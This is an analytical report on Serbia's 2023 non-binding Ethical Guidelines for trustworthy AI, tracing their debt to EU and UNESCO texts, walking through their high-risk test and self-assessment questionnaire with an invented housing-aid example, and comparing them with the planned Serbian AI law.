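# Serbia's 2023 Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence

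## Where the Guidelines came from and what they took from the EU and UNESCO

Serbia's "Ethical Guidelines for the Development, Application and Use of Reliable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence" (the Guidelines) are a 41-page set of non-binding recommendations for anyone who builds, buys or uses AI systems in the country. The government adopted them on 23 March 2023. They contain four general principles, seven conditions that an AI system should meet, a list of high-risk systems, and a questionnaire that organisations can use to check their own systems.

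English sources give the Guidelines different names because the two adjectives in the Serbian title are hard to translate. *Pouzdana* can mean reliable, robust or trustworthy, and *odgovorna* can mean responsible or accountable. Universidad de los Andes' repository entry, *Ethical Guidelines for Development, Implementation and Use*, uses "robust and accountable", while law firm Schönherr's newsletter, *Serbia adopts ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2023), uses "reliable and responsible".

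### Adoption, addressees and legal force

The Guidelines grew out of the Government of Serbia's *Стратегија развоја вештачке интелигенције у Републици Србији за период 2020–2025. година* (2019), the national AI strategy for 2020–2025, published in the Official Gazette on 31 December 2019. Its introduction puts economic growth, better public services and skills for future jobs first, then adds that AI in Serbia should develop safely and in line with internationally recognised ethical principles. The English version lists "ethical and safe application" as one of five specific objectives, with three measures under it: protecting personal data, preventing discrimination, and ensuring responsible development "in compliance with international ethical standards". So the decision to work from foreign models predates the Guidelines by more than three years.

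The Government of Serbia adopted the Guidelines on 23 March 2023 through a Conclusion published in Official Gazette 23/2023. Some sources give February as the month of adoption because the finished text is dated February 2023. A Conclusion is a type of government act, and this one is a non-binding recommendation. In its announcement the same day, the government spoke of a "preventive mechanism" and of ways to verify that systems based on machine learning meet the highest ethical and security standards. In practice, this verification consists only of an organisation answering questions about itself.

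The recommendation addresses the public sector first: all state, provincial and local bodies, public enterprises, and holders of public powers (organisations outside the ordinary administration that perform official functions). It then addresses other companies and persons. Although the government can normally give its own ministries instructions, it only recommended the Guidelines to them, as it did to private firms. Writing in a law journal, Milenković, Vračar and Pešterić (2025) described the Guidelines as a supplement to the strategy and noted that Serbia still had no binding legislation devoted solely to AI. General laws, such as those on data protection, applied to AI systems throughout.

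### The three foreign texts

The closest model for the Guidelines was the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which are also voluntary. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented them on 8 April 2019. The Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and robust, where "robust" covers both the technology and the social setting in which people use it. For the ethical component, the group set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It then turned these into seven requirements that a system should meet, with a list of questions for each. Organisations tried out the questions in the second half of 2019, and the group published the final version as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The Serbian Guidelines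 have a similar structure.

The other acknowledged ancestor is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's member states adopted in November 2021. According to Schönherr, Serbian representatives helped to write it. It too is voluntary, but its main addressees are states, and UNESCO asks them to take whatever steps are needed, legislation included. The text has four values, which serve as broad ideals:

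- human rights and dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful and just societies

Ten principles make these values more concrete, and eleven areas of policy action follow, from data and health to gender and culture.

The third text was the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a binding regulation, the future EU AI Act, which sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few practices, put heavy duties on the makers of high-risk systems, require some disclosure for others, and place no new duties on the rest. When Serbia adopted the Guidelines in March 2023, EU legislators had not yet agreed on the final law, which came in 2024. The Guidelines took the idea of a separate high-risk group from the proposal.

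### The four principles

The Serbian principles are explainability and verifiability, dignity, prohibition of harm, and fairness. Two are close to the expert group's versions, and the other two differ.

Schönherr explains the principle of **explainability and verifiability** as transparency that someone can check throughout the system's life. When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the refusal is explainable if the applicant can learn which facts counted against her. It is verifiable if someone can establish from the data and records that those facts drove the result. A system may give a fluent explanation that nobody can check, or pass an audit even though its refusals still baffle customers. The expert group's principle of explicability named only explainability, although the group also discussed traceability and auditability, partly as substitutes when a full explanation is impossible.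 The Serbian Guidelines include verifiability in the principle's title, which makes it a separate requirement. This wording is an improvement, though the principle is more useful when someone is responsible for the checking.

**Dignity** replaces the expert group's principle of respect for human autonomy. Schönherr summarises it as meaning that an AI system must in no way subordinate people to its functions. The change matters in some cases because dignity concerns how others treat a person, whatever she has agreed to, while autonomy concerns her ability to decide for herself. Autonomy therefore applies most obviously to manipulation and to choices that a machine quietly makes for her. If a warehouse worker has consented to software that times her every movement, one could still object on grounds of dignity. A shopping site that politely steers customers towards bad purchases is easier to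 criticise on grounds of autonomy.

The swap made only a limited difference. The expert group's account of autonomy already warned against subordinating people, and the group counted dignity among the fundamental rights on which its principles rest. The Serbian drafters dropped autonomy as a heading but kept human agency as the first of their seven conditions. Schönherr also lists the protection of free action, opinion and decision-making among the document's main goals.

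**Prohibition of harm** is nearly the same in both texts. A system must be safe and have mechanisms for avoiding damage to people and their property, and nobody may use it for malicious purposes. **Fairness**, in the Serbian version, protects people's rights and integrity, with particular attention to sensitive groups such as persons with disabilities. The expert group also included procedural fairness, meaning that people should be able to contest decisions that an AI system made or influenced, and to seek redress. Schönherr's short newsletter describes the Serbian principle only as protection, but it may have left the rest out.

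### The seven conditions

Because a principle such as dignity is hard to check directly, the Guidelines set seven conditions, and a system that meets them counts as respecting the principles. These conditions clearly draw on the seven requirements of the EU's expert group, since they come in the same order and most of the names are translations.

| Serbian condition, in Schönherr's English | EU expert group's requirement | What the requirement involves, per the European Commission | Nearest principle in UNESCO's text |
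|---|---|---|---|
| Action (mediation, control, participation) and supervision | Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system | Human oversight and determination |
| Technical reliability and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Resilience, accuracy, reproducible results, a fallback plan | Safety and security |
| Privacy, data protection and data management | Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, good-quality data, legitimate access to it | Right to privacy, and data protection |
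| Transparency | Transparency | Traceability, suitable explanations, telling people that they are dealing with AI | Transparency and explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and equality | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, involvement of those affected | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Social and environmental well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, future generations included, and care for the environment | Sustainability |
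| Responsibility | Accountability | Audits, clear responsibility for outcomes, accessible redress | Responsibility and accountability |

The small differences mostly support the case for copying. The strangely named condition "Action (mediation, control, participation)" sits across from "human agency" in the table. English "agency" has no neat Serbian equivalent, and the three words in brackets look like an attempt to cover its meaning. "Responsibility" and "accountability" are the same word in Serbian. The only change that might be substantive is in the fifth row, where "equality" replaces "fairness", and even there the drafters may just have wanted to avoid repeating the name of a principle.

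A company that already works through the EU checklist will find little new in Serbia's Guidelines. Serbia is a small market next to a large one, so this overlap is sensible.

### How much of UNESCO's text is there

The Guidelines also state that they contain the principles of the UNESCO Recommendation. Law firms have repeated this, sometimes more strongly. Morrison Foerster wrote that the Guidelines incorporate those principles, and Schönherr wrote that they "largely rely" on the Recommendation.

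The claim mostly holds for the Guidelines' content. Seven of UNESCO's ten principles have an obvious counterpart among the conditions (see the last column of the table), and half of an eighth, "proportionality and do no harm", reappears in the prohibition of harm. Dignity also has a strong precedent in UNESCO's text, as part of the first of its four values. UNESCO states there that no human being should be "harmed or subordinated" during any phase of a system's life.

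Similarities between the Guidelines and UNESCO's Recommendation are weak evidence that the Guidelines drew on it. The EU and UNESCO texts overlap so heavily that a drafter who copied the EU's seven requirements would have covered most of the UNESCO principles without reading the Recommendation. Clearer evidence of UNESCO's influence would be material from the places where the Recommendation went further than the EU's expert group or put things differently, and the Guidelines contain less of that.

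Under its proportionality principle, UNESCO asks for a justification of the choice to use AI at all. The Serbian principles and conditions have no heading for this. UNESCO says the method has to be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights, and should suit the context and have rigorous scientific foundations. For example, a city that wanted face-matching cameras to catch people travelling without a ticket would have to explain why fare-dodging calls for face-matching before it considered whether the cameras meet the seven Serbian conditions, such as being accurate, secure and unbiased. Two other UNESCO principles, on public awareness and literacy and on governance that involves many stakeholders, also have no condition of their own.

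The Guidelines also provide for weaker oversight than UNESCO's Recommendation. UNESCO asks governments to adopt a regulatory framework under which public authorities, in particular, assess the ethical impact of their AI systems, with external review. Where states buy AI for sensitive fields such as policing, welfare or health care, it wants appropriate authorities, including independent data protection authorities, to monitor the effects. It also calls for "strong enforcement mechanisms" and for redress when systems cause harm. The Serbian counterpart is the questionnaire, which organisations fill in themselves. UNESCO asks public authorities for self-assessment too, but it wants the assessment to be transparent, to begin with whether AI is appropriate, and to end in a prohibition if the use would violate the state's human rights obligations.

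The difference in audience partly explains these omissions. UNESCO was writing for states, while the Guidelines were written largely for the people who make and use AI systems. Some of what is missing, such as setting up a regulator, belongs in a law rather than a questionnaire. But the Guidelines are addressed first to the Serbian state, which UNESCO wanted to take these measures, so the explanation is weaker than it would be if they were only for private companies.

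The sharpest difference concerns uses that UNESCO rejects altogether. Its Recommendation states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, explained in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights and fundamental freedoms. The EU's 2021 proposal also included a ban on social scoring by public authorities and limits on live facial recognition by police in public places.

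UNESCO had already concluded that AI should not be used for social scoring, but the Guidelines have no category of forbidden uses. Their most serious category is the high-risk system, which is permitted subject to special analysis. An official who wanted to score citizens would still have to reconcile the plan with general principles such as dignity and fairness, and might well fail.

One possible reason the Guidelines don't rule out particular AI systems is that the EU expert group's text, from which the Serbian drafters took their structure, is a method for making a given system trustworthy rather than a list of systems to reject. The Guidelines' voluntary status doesn't explain the omission, because UNESCO's Recommendation is also voluntary and does rule out some uses. This is the only point on which the drafters did not adopt a clear limit found in both the UNESCO text and the EU bill.

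### Why Serbia followed EU rules

The Guidelines give a legal reason for following the EU. Serbia is a candidate for membership and has a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU, the type of treaty the EU signs with Western Balkan countries preparing to join. Article 72 of the agreement commits Serbia to gradually bringing its existing and future laws into line with EU law. At the time, the law firm Schönherr called the Guidelines another step in harmonising Serbia's legislation with the EU's, and Chambers' *How is Serbia Responding to the Rapid Growth of Artificial Intelligence?* also mentioned Serbia's candidacy when describing how the country regulates AI.

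Article 72 explains the general direction of the Guidelines but did not require them, because the duty concerns EU law. In early 2023 the AI Act was still a proposal, and the expert group's guidelines were never law. Serbia was preparing for an obligation it expected to have later, using a type of act that it could adopt quickly and would not have to repeal if the EU's final text turned out differently.

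Morrison Foerster describes the Guidelines as groundwork for Serbian legislation aligned with the EU AI Act, which would make them provisional from the start. The law article *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* ("Legal and ethical principles of regulating artificial intelligence") gives them a similar role. It argues that lawmakers should settle their principles before they write detailed provisions, since otherwise the planned AI law could contradict itself or conflict with other laws. It therefore examines the Guidelines as one possible source of such principles, along with the Asilomar principles (from a 2017 conference of AI researchers), those of the OECD and the United States, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

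## How a system is classified and assessed under the Guidelines

An organisation that follows the Guidelines first works out whether its system is high-risk. It then answers the questionnaire and uses technical recommendations to fix any problems it finds.

### The high-risk test

The Guidelines define a high-risk system as one that tends to breach their principles and conditions but does not necessarily do so. This definition is hard to apply on its own because an organisation usually has to examine a system to find out whether it tends to be unfair, and the classification is supposed to determine how closely the organisation looks. In practice, a system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component that needs a third-party conformity assessment or if it appears on a list.

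A safety component is a part whose failure could endanger people, such as the software that stops an industrial robot when a worker steps too close. In a third-party conformity assessment, an independent body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The classification test is fairly easy to apply because product-safety law already specifies which products need this assessment. The EU's 2021 proposal had a very similar test.

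The list takes more judgement. Its EU counterpart, Annex III of the proposal, had eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

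The Serbian list has nine areas. It covers two kinds of system that Annex III did not single out: recommender systems on large platforms, and systems that public bodies use to make decisions by processing personal data.

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. In June 2023, three months after Serbia adopted the Guidelines, the European Parliament proposed adding the largest social media platforms' recommender systems to Annex III, but the final EU AI Act left them out. Serbia was therefore ahead of the EU on this point, although the Guidelines are non-binding and unlikely to change how global platforms rank videos.

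The entry on public bodies matters more because it is broader than Annex III, which covered official decisions only in particular fields, such as benefits or asylum. Software that allocates parking permits to residents would probably have fallen outside Annex III, but the Serbian entry covers it if it processes personal data. This breadth suits a document addressed first to the state, but it puts a great deal of routine administrative software in the same class as face recognition, and officials who see the label too often may stop taking it seriously.

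The Serbian list is also open, so a system that isn't on it may still be high-risk. Under the EU proposal, the Commission could add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. An open list causes little trouble in voluntary guidelines, but it would be awkward in a binding law because companies need to know whether expensive duties apply to them.

The Guidelines permit high-risk systems but do not cover systems that an AI law prohibits. This exclusion did not apply to any system, because Serbia had no such law when it adopted the Guidelines, and Zunic Law, a Serbian firm, still described one as pending after the government adopted its second AI strategy in January 2025.

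### Who answers the questionnaire, and when

The Guidelines set out two methods for meeting the seven conditions. Zunic Law explains that the technical method is a set of recommendations that guide a system towards reliable behaviour, while the non-technical method is the questionnaire, which an organisation uses to check whether it has met the conditions. An organisation may add its own conditions if they fit the principles.

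Whoever builds, buys or uses a system answers the questions at the planning stage and again at every later stage. Repeating them is sensible because answers go out of date. A system that was accurate when a hospital bought it can become less accurate as the patients change, and a new use can raise problems that nobody had considered.

A buyer will often be unable to answer alone. Two lawyers at JPM Serbia and a professor at Sinergija University describe this in CEE Legal Matters' *Trustworthy AI*, which presents a self-assessment questionnaire that they developed for clients and organised under the same seven headings. The organisation using the system answers most of their questions, but it has to get some of the information from the provider, such as whether the training data reflected the way the buyer will use the system. (The article also wrongly calls the Guidelines obligatory for public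 bodies.)

The lawyers' version gives a good idea of how much ground the seven headings cover:

| Condition | Matters that the lawyers' questionnaire covers |
|---|---|
| Human action and supervision | How the system influences decisions; whether the people affected trust and accept it; how much human control remains |
| Technical reliability and safety | Protection against attack and misuse; accuracy; what happens when the system fails; whether results are reproducible |
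| Privacy and data management | Quality and relevance of the data; who has access; respect for people's rights over their data |
| Transparency | Whether someone can trace and explain what the system did; openness about its limitations |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and equality | Bias from poor or incomplete data; access for people with disabilities; consultation with those affected |
| Social and environmental well-being | Environmental impact; effects on employees and their relations at work; effects on institutions and democracy |
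| Responsibility | Whether internal and external auditors can evaluate the system; how the organisation settles liability and repairs harm |

An honest self-assessment will be much more informative about the matters that have factual answers, such as who can open a database, than about those like the effect on democracy, where a small software firm can write little except its opinion.

### Three degrees of human control

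Under the first condition, the Guidelines' questionnaire distinguishes three degrees of human control, which also appear in the EU expert group's work. These could apply, for example, to software that a hospital uses to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene at every stage of the system's decision-making. A nurse confirms or changes each patient's place in the queue.
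- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while they design the system and while they monitor its operation. The software orders the queue by itself, and a nurse watches and steps in when something looks wrong.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide when to use it, if at all. The hospital's managers may decide that the software should never rank children.

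These forms of oversight can overlap, since a hospital whose nurses confirm every decision still needs managers who can withdraw the software. More control over single decisions is not always better, because a nurse who has to confirm 300 rankings a day will soon confirm them without reading them. The expert group warned that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

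### The EU's checklist

The questionnaire's EU counterpart is the expert group's 2020 checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It also uses the three degrees of human control and includes a question about a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation.

ALTAI begins with questions about fundamental rights, including discrimination and children's rights, before turning to the seven requirements. Its web version converts the answers into a chart of how far a system meets each requirement and suggests improvements. The Serbian Guidelines put questions and recommendations in one document and provide no score. A chart helps managers see quickly where a system is weak, but it is less precise than it looks because the people who built the system usually supply the answers.

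### The technical recommendations and their sources

The technical recommendations describe what developers and users should do about each condition. One of the more useful recommendations is that the person supervising a system should have the power to suspend it temporarily. Without that power, a supervisor who notices a fault can only report it while the system continues to make decisions.

Much of the other advice closely follows material that technology companies wrote for their own developers. The Guidelines acknowledge this only once, crediting IBM for two hotel examples. Both come from IBM's *Everyday ethics for AI*, a guide in which a project team builds a virtual concierge for hotel rooms. In IBM's fairness example, the team learns that the hotel values diversity, so it makes sure that nobody uses data on guests' race or gender to target or exclude certain groups. When the team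 finds bias in guest data inherited from the hotel, it trains the system further on a larger and more diverse dataset.

The Guidelines' advice on technical reliability matches Google's too closely for coincidence, though they do not credit the company. Google's *Responsible AI 实践*, a bilingual edition of its recommended practices, contains the same advice with the same illustrations. Developers should choose performance measures that suit the system's purpose. A fire alarm should catch nearly every fire, even if it sometimes gives a false alarm. Developers should also examine the raw data and avoid mistaking correlation for cause, such as concluding that basketball shoes make people taller because the people who buy them are taller on average.

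The two texts also share a section on testing that includes *poka-yoke*, a Japanese term from quality engineering for designs that make a mistake impossible or catch it immediately. A model built this way gives no prediction if an important input is missing. Both texts recommend working out who might want to attack a system and how, and both mention CleverHans, a software tool for testing models against inputs altered to fool them.

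Two engineers could give the same advice about testing independently, but it is unlikely that both would mention basketball shoes. Google's text came first, since a copy of Google AI's *Responsible AI Practices* dated 3 March 2019 already contains the shoes, the fire alarm and *poka-yoke*. The Guidelines must have drawn on it, either directly or through another document that had copied it.

A third company source, which the Guidelines also do not credit, is the Responsible AI Standard that Microsoft (2022) published nine months before Serbia adopted the Guidelines. Microsoft told its teams to document a system's capabilities, intended uses, uses that need extra care, "operational factors and settings" for responsible use, limitations, and evidence of its accuracy. The recommendations under the first Serbian condition closely match this list. Where Microsoft has "operational factors", the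 Serbian text has *operativne fakture* ("operational invoices"), which is one letter away from the Serbian for "operational factors".

The same part of the Guidelines follows Microsoft's advice that supervisors should know how to interpret a system, when to override it, and how to guard against automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output). Under social and environmental well-being, the Guidelines follow Microsoft on assessing impact, telling people that they are dealing with AI, and comparing how well a system serves different groups. Lists like these are less distinctive than the basketball shoes example, but so many matches make a common origin very likely. Some of the wording may also have reached the questionnaire in CEE Legal Matters, which has users ask providers for most of the items on Microsoft's list, in the same order.

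Reusing good advice is fine, and the companies had more practical experience with these systems than the Serbian government did. But the missing credits make it harder for Serbian readers to find updates to that advice. Google has since added material on generative AI to its page, including advice on testing how a model responds to malicious requests.

Microsoft, where the advice originated, required its teams to complete an impact assessment early, have named reviewers check it, and obtain all required approvals before development started. Teams also had to report sensitive uses to a central Office of Responsible AI. A Serbian ministry can follow the same assessment and approval steps, but the Guidelines give it no outside office to report to.

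### An invented example: ranking applicants for housing aid

The city in this example, its software and the wording of its questions are all invented. The city has far more applicants than subsidised flats. A vendor offers it a system that scores each application on income, household size and current housing, then ranks the families.

The software is on the list because a public body would use it to make decisions by processing personal data, even though it isn't a safety component. The city may use it, subject to special analysis. A housing officer and a city lawyer work through the questionnaire before anyone signs a contract.

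The city first answers "yes" when asked whether an officer can change the ranking, because she has to approve the list. It then finds that she would get 300 names on a Friday afternoon, with scores but no reasons, so she could not really intervene in individual decisions. The city had planned to describe this as a human in the loop. To make that description true, it would have to show her the reasons for each score and give her time to read them. It should also name someone who can suspend the system.

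**What happens when information is missing?** The vendor explains that the software reads an empty income field as zero. A well-paid applicant whose tax record failed to load would therefore appear to have no income and rise towards the top of the ranking. This is a clear "no" on reliability, but it is easy to fix. Under the Guidelines' *poka-yoke* advice, the software should pass an incomplete application to an officer instead of scoring it.

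To check whether the system works equally well for different groups, the city tests it on 500 old applications that caseworkers have re-examined and found equally urgent. All 500 should be on the priority list.

| Applicants | Urgent cases | On the priority list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registered address | 400 | 320 (80%) | 80 (20%) |
| Without a registered address | 100 | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) |
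| All | 500 | 375 (75%) | 125 (25%) |

The overall figure of 75% doesn't show that the system misses families without a registered address more than twice as often as other families. This is why Google recommends checking error rates for each subgroup. Microsoft also had teams set a maximum acceptable difference between groups before testing. If the city had set a limit of 5 percentage points, a gap of 25 would be hard to justify.

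The cause is the training data. The vendor trained the model on the city's past awards, treating an award as a sign of need. But families without a registered address often missed the city's letters and lost their places, so the model learned to rank such families lower. IBM's hotel team solved its problem with a larger, more diverse dataset. In the city's case, more records of the same kind would only repeat the error, so caseworkers need to reassess how urgent the old cases were.

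**Does the system need all the data it uses?** The software also uses arrears on electricity bills, and neither the city nor the vendor can explain why. The city can remove this data and run the test again.

A refused family cannot find out why it was refused, because the vendor treats the scoring formula as a trade secret. The family knows only that it came 212th, which gives it very little to put in an appeal. This affects fairness as well as transparency, because the Serbian principle of fairness, in Zunic Law's fuller summary, includes being able to challenge a system's decisions and seek legal protection.

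The draft contract forbids outside auditors from examining the system, so the answer on responsibility is also "no". Social and environmental well-being is less of a problem for the city because the model is small and uses little electricity, although the officers want to know who would be held responsible for a bad ranking.

### What follows from a "no"

The Guidelines set no score or pass mark, and the answers have no automatic consequences. Each "no" identifies a condition the system doesn't yet meet, and the city then decides whether to repair the system, delay it, drop it or launch it anyway.

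For a buyer like the city, most of the questionnaire's value probably comes from the planning stage. Before signing, the city can make audit access and usable explanations conditions of the purchase, and the vendor has a reason to agree. A year later, with the old procedure gone and the officers reassigned, the city would have to pay for the same changes or do without them.

One advantage of having no score is that the city can't use good marks for low electricity use to offset unfair treatment of some families. That fits the Guidelines' general approach. According to Zunic Law, a reliable and responsible system must be technically reliable, lawful and ethical, and success on one count does not make up for failure on another. But a city council comparing two vendors would get two sets of written answers and no common measure.

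The city also does not have to submit its answers to anyone or publish them. Applicants might get them by filing a request under Serbia's law on access to public information, but they would first have to know that the assessment existed. A private company's answers would be even harder to get.

Completing the questionnaire does not remove any legal duties. Zunic Law notes that Serbian rules on data protection, consumer protection, contractual liability and discrimination already apply to AI systems, and singles out the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The city could answer "yes" to every question and still break the law by skipping that assessment. A "no" can also have legal consequences outside the Guidelines. If the families without a registered address belong mostly to one ethnic group, the test results may be evidence of unlawful discrimination, which the city would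 already have when it launched the system.

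## The case for voluntary rules, and the binding law meant to follow

The case for keeping the Guidelines voluntary was largely about timing. Their conclusion presents them as a framework for use while the EU was still developing firmer rules. The Government of Serbia announced a preventive mechanism under which organisations would look for problems before a system harmed anyone, and they could start without waiting for parliament to pass a law.

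### Why a voluntary text made sense

The argument for voluntary rules that has held up best is that they can be adopted quickly. Three and a half years after the government adopted the Guidelines, Serbia still had no official draft of an AI law. If the government had insisted on binding rules from the start, developers and officials would have had no guidance in the meantime.

A government can also revise a Conclusion more easily than a law, which is useful in a field that changes quickly. ChatGPT was less than four months old when Serbia adopted the Guidelines. DAN's *Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026) reports similar comments made in June 2026 by Irena Đorđević Šušić of NALED, a Serbian business association with a seat in the working group on the AI law. She said that regulation has to be flexible because AI develops so fast, and that the EU might already amend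 its own AI Act. But the Serbian government doesn't appear to have used this flexibility, since the 2023 text still seems to be current.

Defenders of voluntary rules also want to avoid holding back a young industry. A start-up can answer a questionnaire cheaply, while an outside certificate may cost more than its first product earns. At a NALED event in June 2026, Neda Trifunović of the start-up Reputeo warned that too much regulation without adequate incentives could slow innovation. The worry is reasonable for small firms, but it doesn't explain why the government made the guidelines voluntary for its own ministries too.

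Another argument is that the Guidelines would introduce Serbian organisations to EU concepts early. Schönherr and Morrison Foerster both read them as a step towards EU rules. An organisation that has already decided who can suspend its software will find a legal duty of human oversight more familiar. How much organisations learned depends on how many used the Guidelines.

Finally, the Guidelines set one minimum standard for every sector, while Serbia's existing laws each cover only part of the field. Data protection law, for instance, barely covers software that controls traffic lights without processing personal data, but the seven conditions apply to that software just as they do to a bank's credit model. The standard is weak because it is voluntary, although a buyer can make it binding on a vendor by writing the conditions into a contract.

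### What the government promised in return

The Guidelines also assign the government public consultation, training, and the monitoring and evaluation of their use in the public and private sectors. They leave the details to the responsible minister.

Organisations keep their answers to the questionnaire, so to monitor its use the minister would have had to ask for those answers, or at least survey ministries and companies on whether they had completed it and what they had changed because of it. No such survey or evaluation appears to be public, nor does any record of the promised training. Some of this work may have been done privately, but an unpublished evaluation is of little use to a hospital that wants to know how other hospitals answered the questions.

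The public sector had suitable cases for testing self-assessment. Dragiša Mišković of Serbia's Artificial Intelligence Institute told the NALED event that public bodies were already introducing AI, and gave the example of a system that automatically anonymises court decisions. If that system misses a name, a court could publish the identity of a witness or a child. A completed questionnaire for the system, with a note of what the developers fixed, would have been good evidence that self-assessment works.

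Without monitoring, the debate about binding rules has had to rely on general arguments. NALED's *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, an overview of the planned law, says the law is needed partly to prevent and punish abuses that the 2023 Guidelines alone cannot effectively regulate. That is almost true by definition, since voluntary rules carry no penalties. The overview gives no cases or figures showing how often organisations followed or ignored the Guidelines.

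### The timetable for a law

The binding law meant to follow the Guidelines has been slow to arrive. The ministry responsible for science reportedly set up a working group in May 2024 and wanted a draft by 31 May 2025. Milenković and colleagues, writing in April 2025, still expected a dedicated law soon after the second AI strategy. But according to *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije*, that strategy, which covers 2025–2030, plans for the law to take effect by the end of 2027. *AI laws and regulation in Serbia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the strategies as calling for a "smart" regulatory framework and notes that nobody had announced a precise timeline.

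On 11 June 2026, *Ministarstvo formiralo radnu grupu za izradu nacrta Zakona o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026) reported that the ministry had formed a working group to draft the law. The group had met only once by then. It was probably formed before the announcement, because NALED's *II Kvartalni izveštaj* (2026) lists it among the association's working groups without marking it as new that quarter.

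The ministry then set an earlier date than the strategy's target of 2027. State secretary Marija Gnjatović told Radio Belgrade on 14 August that the deadline was December 2026 and that Serbia was not late, as РТС's *Гњатовић* reported. She was right by the strategy's target, but the law was well behind what lawyers had expected in 2025.

Serbia is probably hurrying to pass an AI law because of EU money. According to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, it must adopt one by the end of 2026, along with other reforms, to receive funds from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, which pays governments in the region for agreed reforms. The push for binding rules therefore seems to have come from outside Serbia, and no review of how the Guidelines were working played a visible part in it.

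When the Belgrade weekly Vreme published its analysis on 6 October, elections were approaching and the AI law still had no official draft, only the Working Version. About twelve weeks remained. That summer, the Ministry of Justice had given the public six weeks to comment on a new data protection bill. A similar consultation on the AI law would have taken half the remaining time, before any EU review or parliamentary debate. No official draft or vote appears to have followed by early December 2026.

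A law adopted in December 2026 would apply fully around the end of 2027, close to the strategy's original date. The text that NALED described in June gives the ministry nine months to write the detailed rules, the new agency twelve months to open its register, and companies twelve months to bring existing systems into line. By then, the Guidelines would have been Serbia's only dedicated rules on AI for almost five years.

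### What the Working Version would make binding

The planned law is clearly related to the Guidelines. Its seven basic principles, as NALED lists them, are the Guidelines' seven conditions in the same order, from human oversight to responsibility. This alone does not show that the drafters built on the Guidelines, because the preamble of the EU AI Act recalls the same seven from the EU expert group. But under transparency, the planned law requires a system's decisions to be understandable, explainable and verifiable. The word "verifiable" may come from the Guidelines, since verifiability was their own addition.

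The table compares the Guidelines with the planned law as it stood in June 2026. NALED warned at the time that the working group would change some provisions.

| Matter | Guidelines | Planned law, according to NALED |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | One special class, high-risk systems | Four classes: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency rules, minimal risk |
| Bans | None | Eight kinds of system |
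| Documentation | Answers to the questionnaire | Technical documentation and risk management; makers keep logs for at least ten years, users for at least six months |
| Check before use | Self-assessment | Internal control for some systems, an accredited outside body for the most sensitive |
| Extra duty for public bodies | None | An assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before they introduce a high-risk system |
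| Register | None | An electronic register of high-risk systems, partly open to the public |
| Supervision | Monitoring, with details left to the minister | An AI agency, alongside the science ministry, inspectorates and the Data Protection Commissioner |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | A report within 2 days if there is an immediate threat to life or mass damage, otherwise within 15 days |
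| Penalties | None | Fines, and an order to withdraw or permanently stop a system |

The bans fill the largest gap between the Guidelines and the UNESCO Recommendation. They cover, among other things, manipulation that people don't notice, the mass collection of photographs for face-recognition databases, and software that infers emotions at work or in schools. Police could use live face recognition in public places only in exceptional cases, with a court order that limits the time and area. In an emergency, they could start without one and request approval within 24 hours.

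Some banned systems will be hard to distinguish from permitted ones. NALED's example of one ban is software that ranks job applicants and excludes people from certain social and economic backgrounds. Software that filters CVs and ranks job applicants is also its example of a high-risk system, which the law would permit. A product's legality would depend on whether its effects are unjustified, which an employer may not discover until the software has been running for months.

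Under the law, the invented city that wanted to rank applicants for housing aid would have to assess how the software would affect applicants' rights before introducing it. The city would also have to record the assessment in the register, so it could no longer keep the results to itself. The vendor would have to test its training data for hidden bias. If officers suspected an error, the city would have to react urgently. NALED gives the example of a municipality that temporarily switches off a system for social services. The Guidelines only recommend that someone should have the power to switch a system off.

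The law would be narrower than the Guidelines in one respect. NALED's list of high-risk areas leaves out recommender systems and the general entry for official decisions based on personal data, both of which the Guidelines had added to the EU's list. Housing aid would still count as high-risk because the list covers access to benefits, but parking permits probably would not. The drafters therefore seem to have gone back to the EU text instead of developing the Serbian one. Đorđević Šušić described the draft as essentially a copy of the European act.

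The fines are much smaller than the EU's. A company that sells or uses a prohibited system would pay between 200,000 and 2 million dinars (roughly €1,700 to €17,000). Under the EU AI Act, the maximum for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Serbian fine would have little effect on a large platform, so enforcement would depend mainly on an agency willing to order companies to withdraw their products.

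### Objections to the Working Version

Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia, a civil society organisation, doubts that the agency would be willing. She told Vreme that the Working Version's structure looks almost copied from the EU AI Act, but that the text leaves out the parts that matter most in Serbia, where she sees weak rule of law and a lack of independent institutions.

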